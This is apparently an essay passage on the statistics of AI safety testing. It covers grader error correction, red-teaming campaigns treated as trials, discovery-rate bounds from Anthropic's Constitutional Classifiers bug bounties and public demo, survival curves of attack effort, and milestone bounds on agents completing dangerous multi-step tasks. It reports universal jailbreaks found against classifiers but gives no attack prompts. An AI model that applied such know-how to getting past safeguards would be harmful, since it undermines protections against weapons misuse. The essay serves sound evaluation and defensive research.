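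Having a person check the flagged answers solves most of this problem. In those 29,956 trials, the grader would flag about 30 acceptable answers, which a person can read in a day or so if they are short. Long agent transcripts would take much longer. If the person judges every flagged answer correctly, the only remaining grading errors are the failures the grader missed, which the sensitivity calculation above covers. A developer can therefore set an automated grader to flag too much rather than too little, as long as people have time to check all the flags.

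*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making speech-processing models safer, compared 500 of a grader's verdicts with the judgments of people who had not seen them. The grader had caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but had also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. The paper gives the rate of missed failures as 3 in 500, but it should be 3 in 186, or 1.6%, because only unsafe answers can be missed. The false-alarm rate of 14% has a limited effect on the results when a large share of answers is unsafe, but if only 1% were unsafe, about 93% of the flags would be false.

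Human labellers also make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a second review of 84 answers on which an automated grader and a human labeller had disagreed. The reviewers, who saw neither earlier verdict, confirmed 58 of the grader's 74 apparent misses and eight of its ten apparent false alarms, and sided with the grader in the other 18 cases. Such a review can only improve the grader's score, because it leaves out answers that the grader and the labeller both got wrong. Rereading a random sample of the answers on which they agreed would reveal some of these shared errors.

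False alarms also accumulate when testers count a prompt as broken after one flag in many attempts. If f is 0.1% and an attacker tries each prompt 1,000 times, each prompt has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, even if the model never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared automated graders with human labels, found that such errors accounted for much of the apparent success of attacks based on heavy repeated sampling.

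### Correcting the score with human labels

When there are too many flags to check by hand, testers can correct the total. The share of trials that a grader flags, q, is made up of real failures that it catches and acceptable trials that it flags by mistake:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate disease prevalence from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f as well as in q. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels, the corrected interval covered the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never covered it for most true rates.

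When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the grader's false-alarm rate, f. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity flags 1.2% of trials. The corrected failure rate is 0.88% if f is 0.5%, but only 0.5% if f is 0.8%. Telling those two false-alarm rates apart takes thousands of labelled acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing labels between acceptable answers and known failures. For a grader with 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, on a system that rarely fails, the rule gives about eight acceptable answers per known failure. A tester who plans to check every flag by hand should instead use the labels for known failures, since only sensitivity matters then.

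Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. For a target rate p₀, a system exactly at the target has an expected flag rate of t = f + (s − f)p₀. With n test trials, m₁ labelled failures and m₀ labelled acceptable answers, the system passes if its flag rate is below

t − 1.645 × √[t(1 − t)/n + p₀²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p₀)²f(1 − f)/m₀].

The last two terms under the root allow for uncertainty about the grader. With a 1% target, 10,000 test trials, s = 80% measured on 100 failures and f = 0.1% measured on 1,000 acceptable answers, a system at the target averages 90 flags. To pass, it would need 74 or fewer if s and f were known exactly, and 66 or fewer once the test allows for their uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty comes from f, the false-alarm rate, and running more test trials does not reduce it.

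Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact bounds instead. Their main simulation uses a target of 25% and 100 random human labels. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 such labels would contain one failure on average, far too few to measure sensitivity.

If people have to label some answers anyway, they could estimate the failure rate from those labels alone and drop the grader. Under a condition that Feng and colleagues derive for large samples, dropping the grader is better when the target is 1%, the true rate is 0.5%, and the grader has 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Raising its sensitivity to 90% would make the grader worth using, but not if its false-alarm rate were 0.5%. Lee and colleagues tried seven real graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate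 enough to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a fairly small model was accurate enough.

All these corrections require the grader to be about as accurate on the test answers as on the labelled ones. The formula that Lee and colleagues use still works if the labelled set has a larger share of failures than the test, as it may when testers collect failures on purpose, but not if s or f changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these rates can differ between models, and that its diagnostic checks would not detect a mismatch between the labelled answers and the test answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The grader makes a different mix of mistakes on each system, so on average it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

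*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that such changes can be large. Its four graders were often close to chance on answers that attacks had drawn from four open-weight models, although earlier studies had found high agreement between graders and people. These answers were a difficult selection, because people labelled only those that another automated grader had already flagged. The result therefore shows how badly graders can sort real failures from false alarms, but not how well they grade ordinary test answers, most of which are plain refusals.

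Using a single grader also makes the results of all the trials correlated, much as sharing a template does, because the grader's biases affect every verdict. Messing had three graders score 141 answers from four models on a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the final score, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 17%. In this test and one on political content, the usual standard errors, which ignore such differences, were 53% to 70% too small. Using three graders and three wordings of the instructions cut the projected error by about half, at nine times the cost.

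Adding graders reduces the error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but contradicted the human labels. Messing also says that finding the most accurate grader requires answers whose correct labels are already known.

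## Red-teaming by people who adapt: the campaign as the trial

Ten versions of one template tend to succeed or fail together, and a tester can estimate how much this reduces the effective sample size. The dependence between an expert's prompts is harder to correct for, because the expert writes each one in response to the earlier answers. Kaur's rule is therefore to count the whole campaign as one trial.

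### A hundred linked attempts

Suppose an expert sends a model 100 prompts over two days and never gets an unsafe answer. If these were 100 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%. That bound requires the same chance of failure on every trial, and here the chance changes as the expert works. It may rise after a partial success, or stay near zero for two days because the expert uses most of the prompts to pursue a single idea that cannot work.

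If each campaign counts as one trial, the results put an upper bound on the probability that a campaign of this kind breaks the system. At 95% confidence, one campaign that fails to break it gives a bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten such campaigns lower the bound to 26%, and it takes 29 to reach 10% and 59 to reach 5%. Kaur warns that counting prompts instead multiplies the sample size by the number of prompts in each campaign, and considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

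A campaign that finds no flaws may still be better evidence of safety than 100 prompts from a fixed list that also find none, since an expert who adapts can reach flaws that no fixed prompt would. How much better depends on how often such campaigns break unsafe systems, which cannot be estimated from the number of prompts.

Campaigns count as separate trials only if they are independent. For Kaur this means restarting with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Campaigns by two experts who swap notes are not independent, and campaigns by two experts who start from the same published jailbreaks are only partly independent.

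### Hours of effort and the rate of discovery

Few developers can pay for 29 expert campaigns. They can instead add up the hours that all the attackers spend and estimate λ, the average number of discoveries per hour. In a very short interval of Δ hours, the chance of a discovery is λΔ. The chance of getting through T hours without one is therefore (1 − λΔ)^(T/Δ), which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

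λ = −ln 0.05/T ≈ 3/T.

This is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. After 3,000 hours without a discovery, the upper bound is one discovery per 1,000 hours. If there was one discovery in T hours, the upper bound is 4.74/T discoveries per hour.

A rate of one per 1,000 hours may sound low, but 100 attackers who each work 100 hours would make about ten discoveries at that rate. A developer can plan the test from the amount of attack effort expected after release. If attackers will spend H hours in total, and the developer accepts a probability r that any of them succeeds, the test needs

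T = H × ln 0.05/ln(1 − r)

clean hours. With r = 10%, that is 28 times as many hours as the attackers will spend. Ten thousand hours of attacks would require 284,000 clean hours of testing.

The derivation assumes a constant discovery rate, so 100 people working for one hour are as likely to succeed as one person working for 100 hours. This is unrealistic if attackers learn as they go. Suppose a flaw takes at least 50 hours of connected work to find. A thousand people who each stop after ten hours will never find it, yet their 10,000 hours without a discovery give an apparent upper bound of one discovery per 3,300 hours. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained collaboration let the government teams build expertise and find more complex flaws than single evaluations allow.

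The formula also assigns every attacker the same discovery rate. If only 300 of the 3,000 hours without a discovery came from people skilled enough to have a real chance, the upper bound for those people is one discovery per 100 hours. A skilled attacker who works for 100 hours could then have up to a 63% chance of success, compared with at most 10% under the pooled bound.

### No universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, then one in 3,700

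*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the largest human red-teaming efforts so far. The team at Anthropic had built classifiers, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. An attacker who needs help with every step of making a weapon would need something like that.

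The researchers invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but no participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

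Nobody recorded how long the participants worked, so Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs. They divided the logs into short, equal intervals and counted an interval as worked if the participant sent at least one query in it. They chose the interval length whose totals best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which the paper reports as "over 3,000". The researchers acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the bound on the discovery rate too low.

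Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in a public demo that February and that one of them found a universal jailbreak.

| | Bug bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| 95% upper bound on the discovery rate | 1 per 1,580 hours (1,080 to 2,480) | 1 per 780 hours |

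The demo result is compatible with the bounty result. Even the lowest bound in the bounty column allows one or two discoveries in 3,700 hours, and the bound of one per 1,000 hours from the rounded figure allows nearly four. If the true rate in both efforts was one discovery per 3,700 hours, the bounty had a 44% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours, a 28% chance in 4,720 hours, and a 13% chance in 7,417 hours, the top of the interval.

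The bounty and the demo were different tests, which this calculation ignores. The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had developed a version that refused very few harmless requests. The demo had eight questions, all related to chemical weapons. Its participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader, while for most of the bounty a participant could resubmit a report only once. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they work.

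The comparison also depends on what counts as a success. Four people got through all eight questions in the demo. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and decided the other two did not meet its criteria. If all four had counted and both efforts had the same discovery rate, the chance of all four falling in the demo's 3,700 hours and none in the bounty's 4,720 would be about 4%. In the bounty, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that released some text after a classifier had flagged it. They excluded the report because the classifiers had worked. Including it would raise the bounty's bound to one per 995 hours.

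Nobody completed the demo in its first five days, so a five-day demo would have recorded no successes. All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. If successes had been equally likely at any time in the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Some delay was expected, because participants had to work through the questions in order and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, but the timing is still a poor fit for a constant rate of discovery.

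### Curves of the time to the first failure

Medical researchers who follow patients until they die or relapse use survival analysis, which can handle rates that change over time. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, recording how much effort came before the first success as well as whether the attack succeeded.

The main tool is a discovery curve, which shows the probability that attackers have broken the system by time t. When a campaign ends before anyone succeeds, the testers know only that the first success would have come later. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The Kaplan–Meier method handles censoring by counting each campaign only while it is still running. Whenever a campaign succeeds, the method multiplies the estimated probability that the system has survived so far by 1 − d/m, where d is the number of campaigns that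 succeed at that moment and m is the number still running just before it.

Imagine ten teams that can each attack a system for up to 100 hours:

| Hour | Event | Teams running before it | Estimated chance that the system survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One team succeeds | 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | One team gives up | 9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | One team succeeds | 8 | 0.79 |
| 60 | Two teams give up | 7 | 0.79 |
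| 90 | One team succeeds | 5 | 0.63 |
| 100 | The test ends | 4 | 0.63 |

The estimated chance that a team breaks the system within 100 hours is 37%. Dividing three successes by ten campaigns gives 30%, but that counts the teams that gave up as if they had worked the full 100 hours and failed. The 37% estimate assumes that those teams would have done as well as the others if they had continued. If they gave up because they were making no progress, 37% is too high.

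A discovery curve also provides a check on the 3/T formula, which assumes a constant rate. If the rate is constant, the logarithm of the survival chance falls in a straight line. If it falls faster towards the end, attackers are learning, and a bound from many short campaigns will be too optimistic about a long one. After a clean test, the curve is flat at zero and gives no information about later hours.

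Talokar and colleagues measure the length of an attack by the number of plans tried rather than by hours. Their automated attacker tries up to ten plans against an AI agent and stops at the first success. They ran it on 176 harmful requests (44 tasks in four versions each). Within ten plans, it succeeded on about 85% of the requests against Qwen3-Next, an open-weight Chinese model, and about 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five models they tested ranked in the same order regardless of how many plans the attacker was allowed.

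They summarise each curve by adding up its height after each plan. If an attacker breaks half the tasks on one model with the first of ten plans and no more after that, the curve stays at 0.5 and the sum is 5. If the attacker breaks half the tasks on another model only with the tenth plan, the sum is 0.5. The attack success rate is 50% for both models, but the second takes ten times as many plans to break.

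They compare groups by their hazard, the chance that the next plan succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. They estimate how a factor such as the language of the attack multiplies this chance, allowing for differences in task difficulty. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard for attacks in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard for attacks in English (95% confidence interval).

The same method could compare two versions of a safeguard, but it doesn't avoid the need for failures. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of discoveries needed, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, is

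discoveries = 4 × 2.8²/(ln h)²,

where h is the ratio of the hazards. Detecting that a new safeguard has halved the hazard takes about 65 discoveries, close to the 70 failures that an ordinary comparison of two rates requires.

### Four safeguards and 21 discoveries

Human red-teaming of a strong safeguard produces far fewer discoveries than that. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran bounties on four generations of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Because the four systems received different amounts of testing, they divided discoveries by the number of queries. The last column below gives a test of each later system against the first.

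| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | |
| Exchange classifier, which reads answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.15 |

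The p-values come from a conditional binomial test. The first two systems had 15 discoveries between them, and the first received 75% of their combined queries. If both had the same discovery rate, each discovery would have had a 75% chance of falling in the first system's campaign, and the chance of 13 or more falling there would be 25%.

None of the three comparisons is significant. The first system's discovery rate was 3.7 times the production system's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.56 to about 157, so the production system could be nearly twice as easy to break as the first or more than a hundred times harder. Detecting a ratio of 3.7 with 80% power would take about a million queries per system.

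Pooling the three later systems, which all check answers in context, gives somewhat better evidence of progress. Together they had eight discoveries in 993,000 queries, and the one-sided p-value against the first system is 0.045. This evidence is still weak, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results and a two-sided test would not be significant.

Even these p-values are too low, because the test treats discoveries as independent events spread at random over the queries. One participant may file several reports based on the same weakness, or several people may use the same idea. If the 13 discoveries in the first system came from six separate ideas and the two in the second system from one, the p-value for that pair rises from 0.25 to 0.46. The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort, since one person may send thousands of small variations while another thinks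 for an hour before sending one. Reporting how many people made the discoveries and how many hours each of them worked would allow a better analysis.

Before testing the third and fourth systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with scoring guides, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the participants more effective, so judging the later systems by their counts may underrate them. But the researchers also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which could have reduced the number of high-risk reports even if the classifiers were no better.

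Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system was the most robust of the four. They estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. That gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, which is weaker than the bound for the 2025 prototype because the test was shorter. The production system may well be better, but we can't conclude that from the hours of testing.

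### How often a campaign breaks an unsafe system

Bounty participants made 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the participants had missed at least one that existed.

Kaur's framework describes such cases with two elicitation rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that the same kind of campaign breaks an acceptable one. After n independent clean campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

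Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ,

and the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 1/Λ.

| Breaks an unsafe system (q₁) | Breaks an acceptable system (q₀) | Factor by which one clean campaign cuts the odds | Clean campaigns needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 12 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.05 | 100 |

For the first row, Kaur calculates that one clean campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts, if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often. In the last row, a campaign nearly always comes back clean whether or not the system is safe, so a clean result provides almost no evidence. Kaur's numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrations and not measurements of any real team.

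The third row shows why a high success rate against unsafe systems is not enough to make a team's clean result informative. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a system is only weak evidence that the system is acceptable. This can happen when the scoring rule is easy to satisfy. In the 2025 bounty, nine reports passed the half-detail standard on more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report passed on more than five. They concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and that many high-scoring answers would be much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

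Raising the ratio to the power n assumes that every unsafe system is equally easy to break. Suppose a team's methods always break 90% of unsafe systems and never break the other 10%, and that acceptable systems never break. One clean campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of ten. Four more clean campaigns using the same methods add no evidence, because any unsafe system that survived the first will survive the rest. With q₁ = 90%, the formula would give a factor of 100,000 for the five campaigns. Campaigns by teams with different methods therefore provide more evidence than repeat campaigns by the same team.

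### Positive controls

Testers can measure q₁ by running the full procedure on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, and recording how often they find the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate, and without it nobody can judge how strongly a campaign that finds nothing suggests the flaw is absent.

Measuring q₁ well takes many campaigns. The table gives exact lower limits, and assumes that the procedure never breaks an acceptable system.

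| Control campaigns that found the flaw | 95% lower limit for q₁ | Smallest factor by which one clean campaign cuts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 9 of 10 | 61% | 2.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 3.9 |

The factors are smaller if the procedure sometimes breaks acceptable systems. Kaur considers the rate at which this happens, q₀, the harder rate to estimate, because testers would have to know that a system is acceptable. When there is no good estimate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀.

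Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found four universal jailbreaks in the oldest of the company's four systems, so that system can serve as a rough positive control. If the production system had been just as weak, with the same rate of universal jailbreaks per query, there would have been about a 32% chance of finding none in its 198,000 queries. Reducing that chance to 5% would have taken about 520,000 queries. The two-stage system received 569,000, which is enough if the researchers required the same level of detail in both campaigns, yet outside experts broke it.

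The control was too easy. Bounty participants could find its flaws, so it measured how well they find flaws of that kind. A useful control has a flaw about as hard to find as the one the developer is worried about.

Anthropic's later work indicates how much its bounties missed. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's archive of completed safety targets, explains that Anthropic may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those a bounty can imitate. The company therefore built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties held between April and September 2026, on the same eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. In an October update, Anthropic (2026) reported that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-classifier combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties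 ran for weeks or months.

In 23 combinations, a more serious jailbreak existed than any that the participants submitted. This is strong evidence that the bounties elicited the most serious flaws at a low rate, although the combinations are not independent trials, since the same questions, classifiers and attackers recur. In one bounty, participants worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the automated system. In a separate test of information leaks, the automated system needed 435 requests to find its first substantial flaw, while human experts needed about 102,200. A discovery rate per query or per hour therefore applies only to the kind of attacker that produced it.

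*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research organisation, attacked four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two successful attacks show that the procedure can work, which makes the other two results more informative than they would be alone. They don't show how often the procedure misses a flaw, since the evidence that Grok and Gemini were unsafe came from the procedure itself. To measure that, FAR.AI would need a system with a flaw that someone else had found, and attackers who didn't know about it.

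## Long agent tasks tested one step at a time

Some evaluations test whether an AI agent could carry out a long dangerous task on its own, such as breaking into a company's network. Success is the unsafe outcome, so a clean run is one where the agent fails, and a null result means it failed in every run.

Complete runs of long agent tasks are expensive. One of UK AISI's simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). To bound the success rate below 0.1%, testers need 2,995 runs without a success, or about 90 billion tokens at 30 million per run. If they cut runs short to save money, the agent may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

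When success is rare, runs of the full task also tend to end at an early step, so most give no evidence about how well the agent would do at the later ones.

### Multiplying the chances of each step

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method. They divided a task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. Before each milestone they prepared a starting state, as if the agent had already completed the earlier steps, and ran the agent several times from there. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the resulting estimate as a product:

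P(whole task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step k, given step k − 1).

Suppose a task has four steps and the agent succeeds at each of them 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 tries. Testers who run each step 100 times will see about ten successes per step. If they multiply the four success rates, their estimate will typically be off by about 64% of the true value. They would need about 24,000 complete runs to get the same precision. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task into milestones never makes the estimate more variable, provided each step is run as many times as the complete task would be.

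If the agent never succeeds at any step, the product of the observed rates is zero, so testers need an upper bound instead. Phuong and colleagues tested two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", and each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. Starting from a uniform prior for each milestone, the researchers put the 97.5% upper limit on the probability of completing the task in one run below 1 in 2,700. That limit covers a single run, but an agent in real use can try again after it fails.

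### What a failed attempt erases

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record of clean runs shows about many attempts. In its model, a task has k milestones in a fixed order, and an attempt is one try at the next milestone. A success moves the agent forward one milestone, while a failure may erase earlier progress. The agent has B attempts to reach the last milestone.

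Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. A hacker could be in this position if defenders shut off all access after one mistake. To finish, the agent needs k successes in a row. This streak can end at attempt k, at attempt k + 1, and so on up to attempt B, which makes B − k + 1 possible positions. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, the streak has probability pᵏ at each position. Adding these probabilities can only overstate the total, so

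P(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) × pᵏ ≈ Bpᵏ.

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has reached. For example, an agent that has rented a server still has it after failing to install a program. It needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are B!/(k!(B − k)!) ways to choose k attempts out of B, which is close to Bᵏ/k! when B is much larger than k. The chosen attempts all succeed with probability pᵏ, so

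P(completion) ≈ (Bp)ᵏ/k!.

Many tasks fall between the two, with progress saved only at certain checkpoints. If checkpoints divide the task into *a* stretches, the agent needs one streak of successes for each stretch, and by the same counting its chance of completing the task is about Bᵃpᵏ/a!. All three approximations hold only when the agent is unlikely to complete any given stretch within the budget. The table shows the chance that an agent completes a four-step task when it succeeds at each step 1% of the time.

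| Attempts | Every failure resets | Progress saved after step 2 | Every step saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.46% | 99% |

Going from 10 to 20 attempts multiplies the risk that an agent finishes the task by about 2.4 if each failure sends it back to the start, but by about 21 if it keeps every step it has completed. An agent that never loses progress will almost certainly finish within 1,000 attempts, even if it fails 99% of the time at every step.

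### Forty clean runs reanalysed

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their model to the forty clean runs on "Implement paper". They asked how many attempts an agent could make before the risk of completion might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The four steps may have different success rates, so they considered every combination of rates that would produce forty clean runs at least 2.5% of the time. The product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, and then

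(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 8.8%.

The chance of getting through all four steps without a failure is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Under full reset, the streak has B − 3 possible positions. The risk stays below 1% with up to 166 positions, which allows the agent 169 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Largest budget with a risk below 1% | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 attempts | Counting bound |
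| All progress | 185 attempts | Computer-assisted proof |
| Nothing but the attempt | 10 attempts | Exact calculation |

The counting bound treats every attempt as a possible start of the streak, but a new pass can start only after the previous one has failed, and a pass that gets beyond the first step uses more than one attempt. The computer-assisted proof allows for this by checking the exact risk across all compatible combinations of rates. The proof cannot go beyond 185 attempts, because with 186 attempts and all four rates at 8.8%, the risk is just over 1%.

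How much progress a failure erases matters far more than the choice of method. If all four rates were 8.8% and the agent kept its progress, it would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. The same forty runs therefore support a risk below 1% if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but allow near-certain completion if it keeps its progress. The runs don't show which rule applies, so testers have to establish it separately, for instance by checking whether the agent can save files or keep access between attempts.

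Running more trials helps much more if failures erase everything:

| Milestones | Clean runs at each | Attempts allowed if every failure resets | Attempts allowed if every step is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

The reset column uses the counting bound. Increasing the runs per milestone from 10 to 20 allows the agent 14 times as many attempts under full reset, but not quite twice as many if it keeps its progress.

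### Dividing the runs among the steps

For a four-step task with full reset, testers should divide their runs about equally. If they had instead spent 25 of the forty runs on one step and five on each of the others, those three steps could have success rates of almost 17%, and the counting bound would cover only 60 attempts instead of 169.

To plan a test, let r be the highest acceptable risk of completion and α the allowed chance of error, 2.5% in this example. For small risks, the total number of clean runs is approximately

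−ln α × [Bᵃ/(a! × r)]^(1/k),

where a is again the number of stretches between checkpoints. Using the exact counts instead of this approximation, and dividing the runs equally, a four-step task with r = 1% needs these totals:

| Attempts in use | Every failure resets | Progress saved after step 2 | Every step saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 96 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 308 | 5,264 |

Dividing the runs equally can be wasteful if the stretches have different lengths. Suppose an agent must complete three steps in a row to reach a checkpoint that saves its progress, and then needs only one more success. If it gets many attempts, it will probably pass the last step eventually, even if it is bad at that step. Ruling this out would take a huge number of runs. Three successes in a row may still be rare, however. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for small risks and many attempts, the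 plan that needs the fewest runs divides nearly all of them equally among the steps of the stretches that remain hard to complete. In their example of this layout, with a target risk of 1 in 10,000, the counting bound requires fewer runs when only the first three steps are tested, once the agent has about 285 attempts. Near such a switch, the best plan gives the last step a reduced share of the runs.

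Testers can also skip steps they know the agent can do. If a failure forces the agent to repeat those steps, each repeat uses up part of its budget. In one six-step example with three uncertain steps and 100 attempts, allowing for these repeats reduces the number of clean runs needed from 78 to 63. Testers have to choose which steps to test, and how often, before they see any results. The totals don't include the work of preparing the starting states.

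### Prepared states that are harder than real ones

These bounds apply to real use only if the agent's chance of succeeding at each step, whatever has happened before, is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. If the prepared states are too hard, the agent is more dangerous than the bound implies, whereas states that are too easy only make the bound cautious. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption, but their method does not test it.

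A prepared state may be too hard because the agent doesn't know what led to it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had a model take over from each. A Qwen model continuing another Qwen run's work solved 46.4% of the tasks from the files alone and 52.5% with a record of what the earlier run had done. If each step of a four-step task lost the same proportion, the product of the steps' success rates would be too low by a factor of about 1.6.

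*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 739 synthetic tasks. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks when given only the most recent part of the history, 52.1% when given structured notes, and 57.9% when given the full history. All six models tested did best with the full history. These were ordinary tasks, so the size of the effect on dangerous ones is unknown. Testers can reduce the problem by giving the agent a full record of the earlier steps.

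A prepared state can also be too easy, because it normally leaves out the model's own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their previous ones, but the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. Testers of reasoning models therefore can't rely on this effect to make their bounds cautious.

### Other routes to the same goal

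A milestone bound covers only agents that pass through the chosen milestones in the chosen order. To test how much this matters, Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with 100 complete runs of each of ten multi-step tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They avoided human-written starting states by starting each later step from one of the agent's own successful runs of the previous step, which is impossible if the agent has never completed that step.

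When a complete run counted as a success only if every intermediate answer was correct and in order, the milestone estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. The exception is weak evidence against the method because it depends on a single success in 100 complete runs. When only the final answer counted, the observed success rate exceeded the milestone method's 97.5% upper limit in seven of the ten tasks. Two exceeded it by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, but others were far above it. On a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the agent found the final answer in 79% of complete runs, while the milestone estimate was 39%.

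Safety depends on the final outcome, so this error is in the dangerous direction. The tasks were also chosen to be highly sequential, which favours the milestone method. An agent trying to obtain money or computing power in the real world would have many more routes, and clean runs on one route put no upper bound on its success rate on the others.

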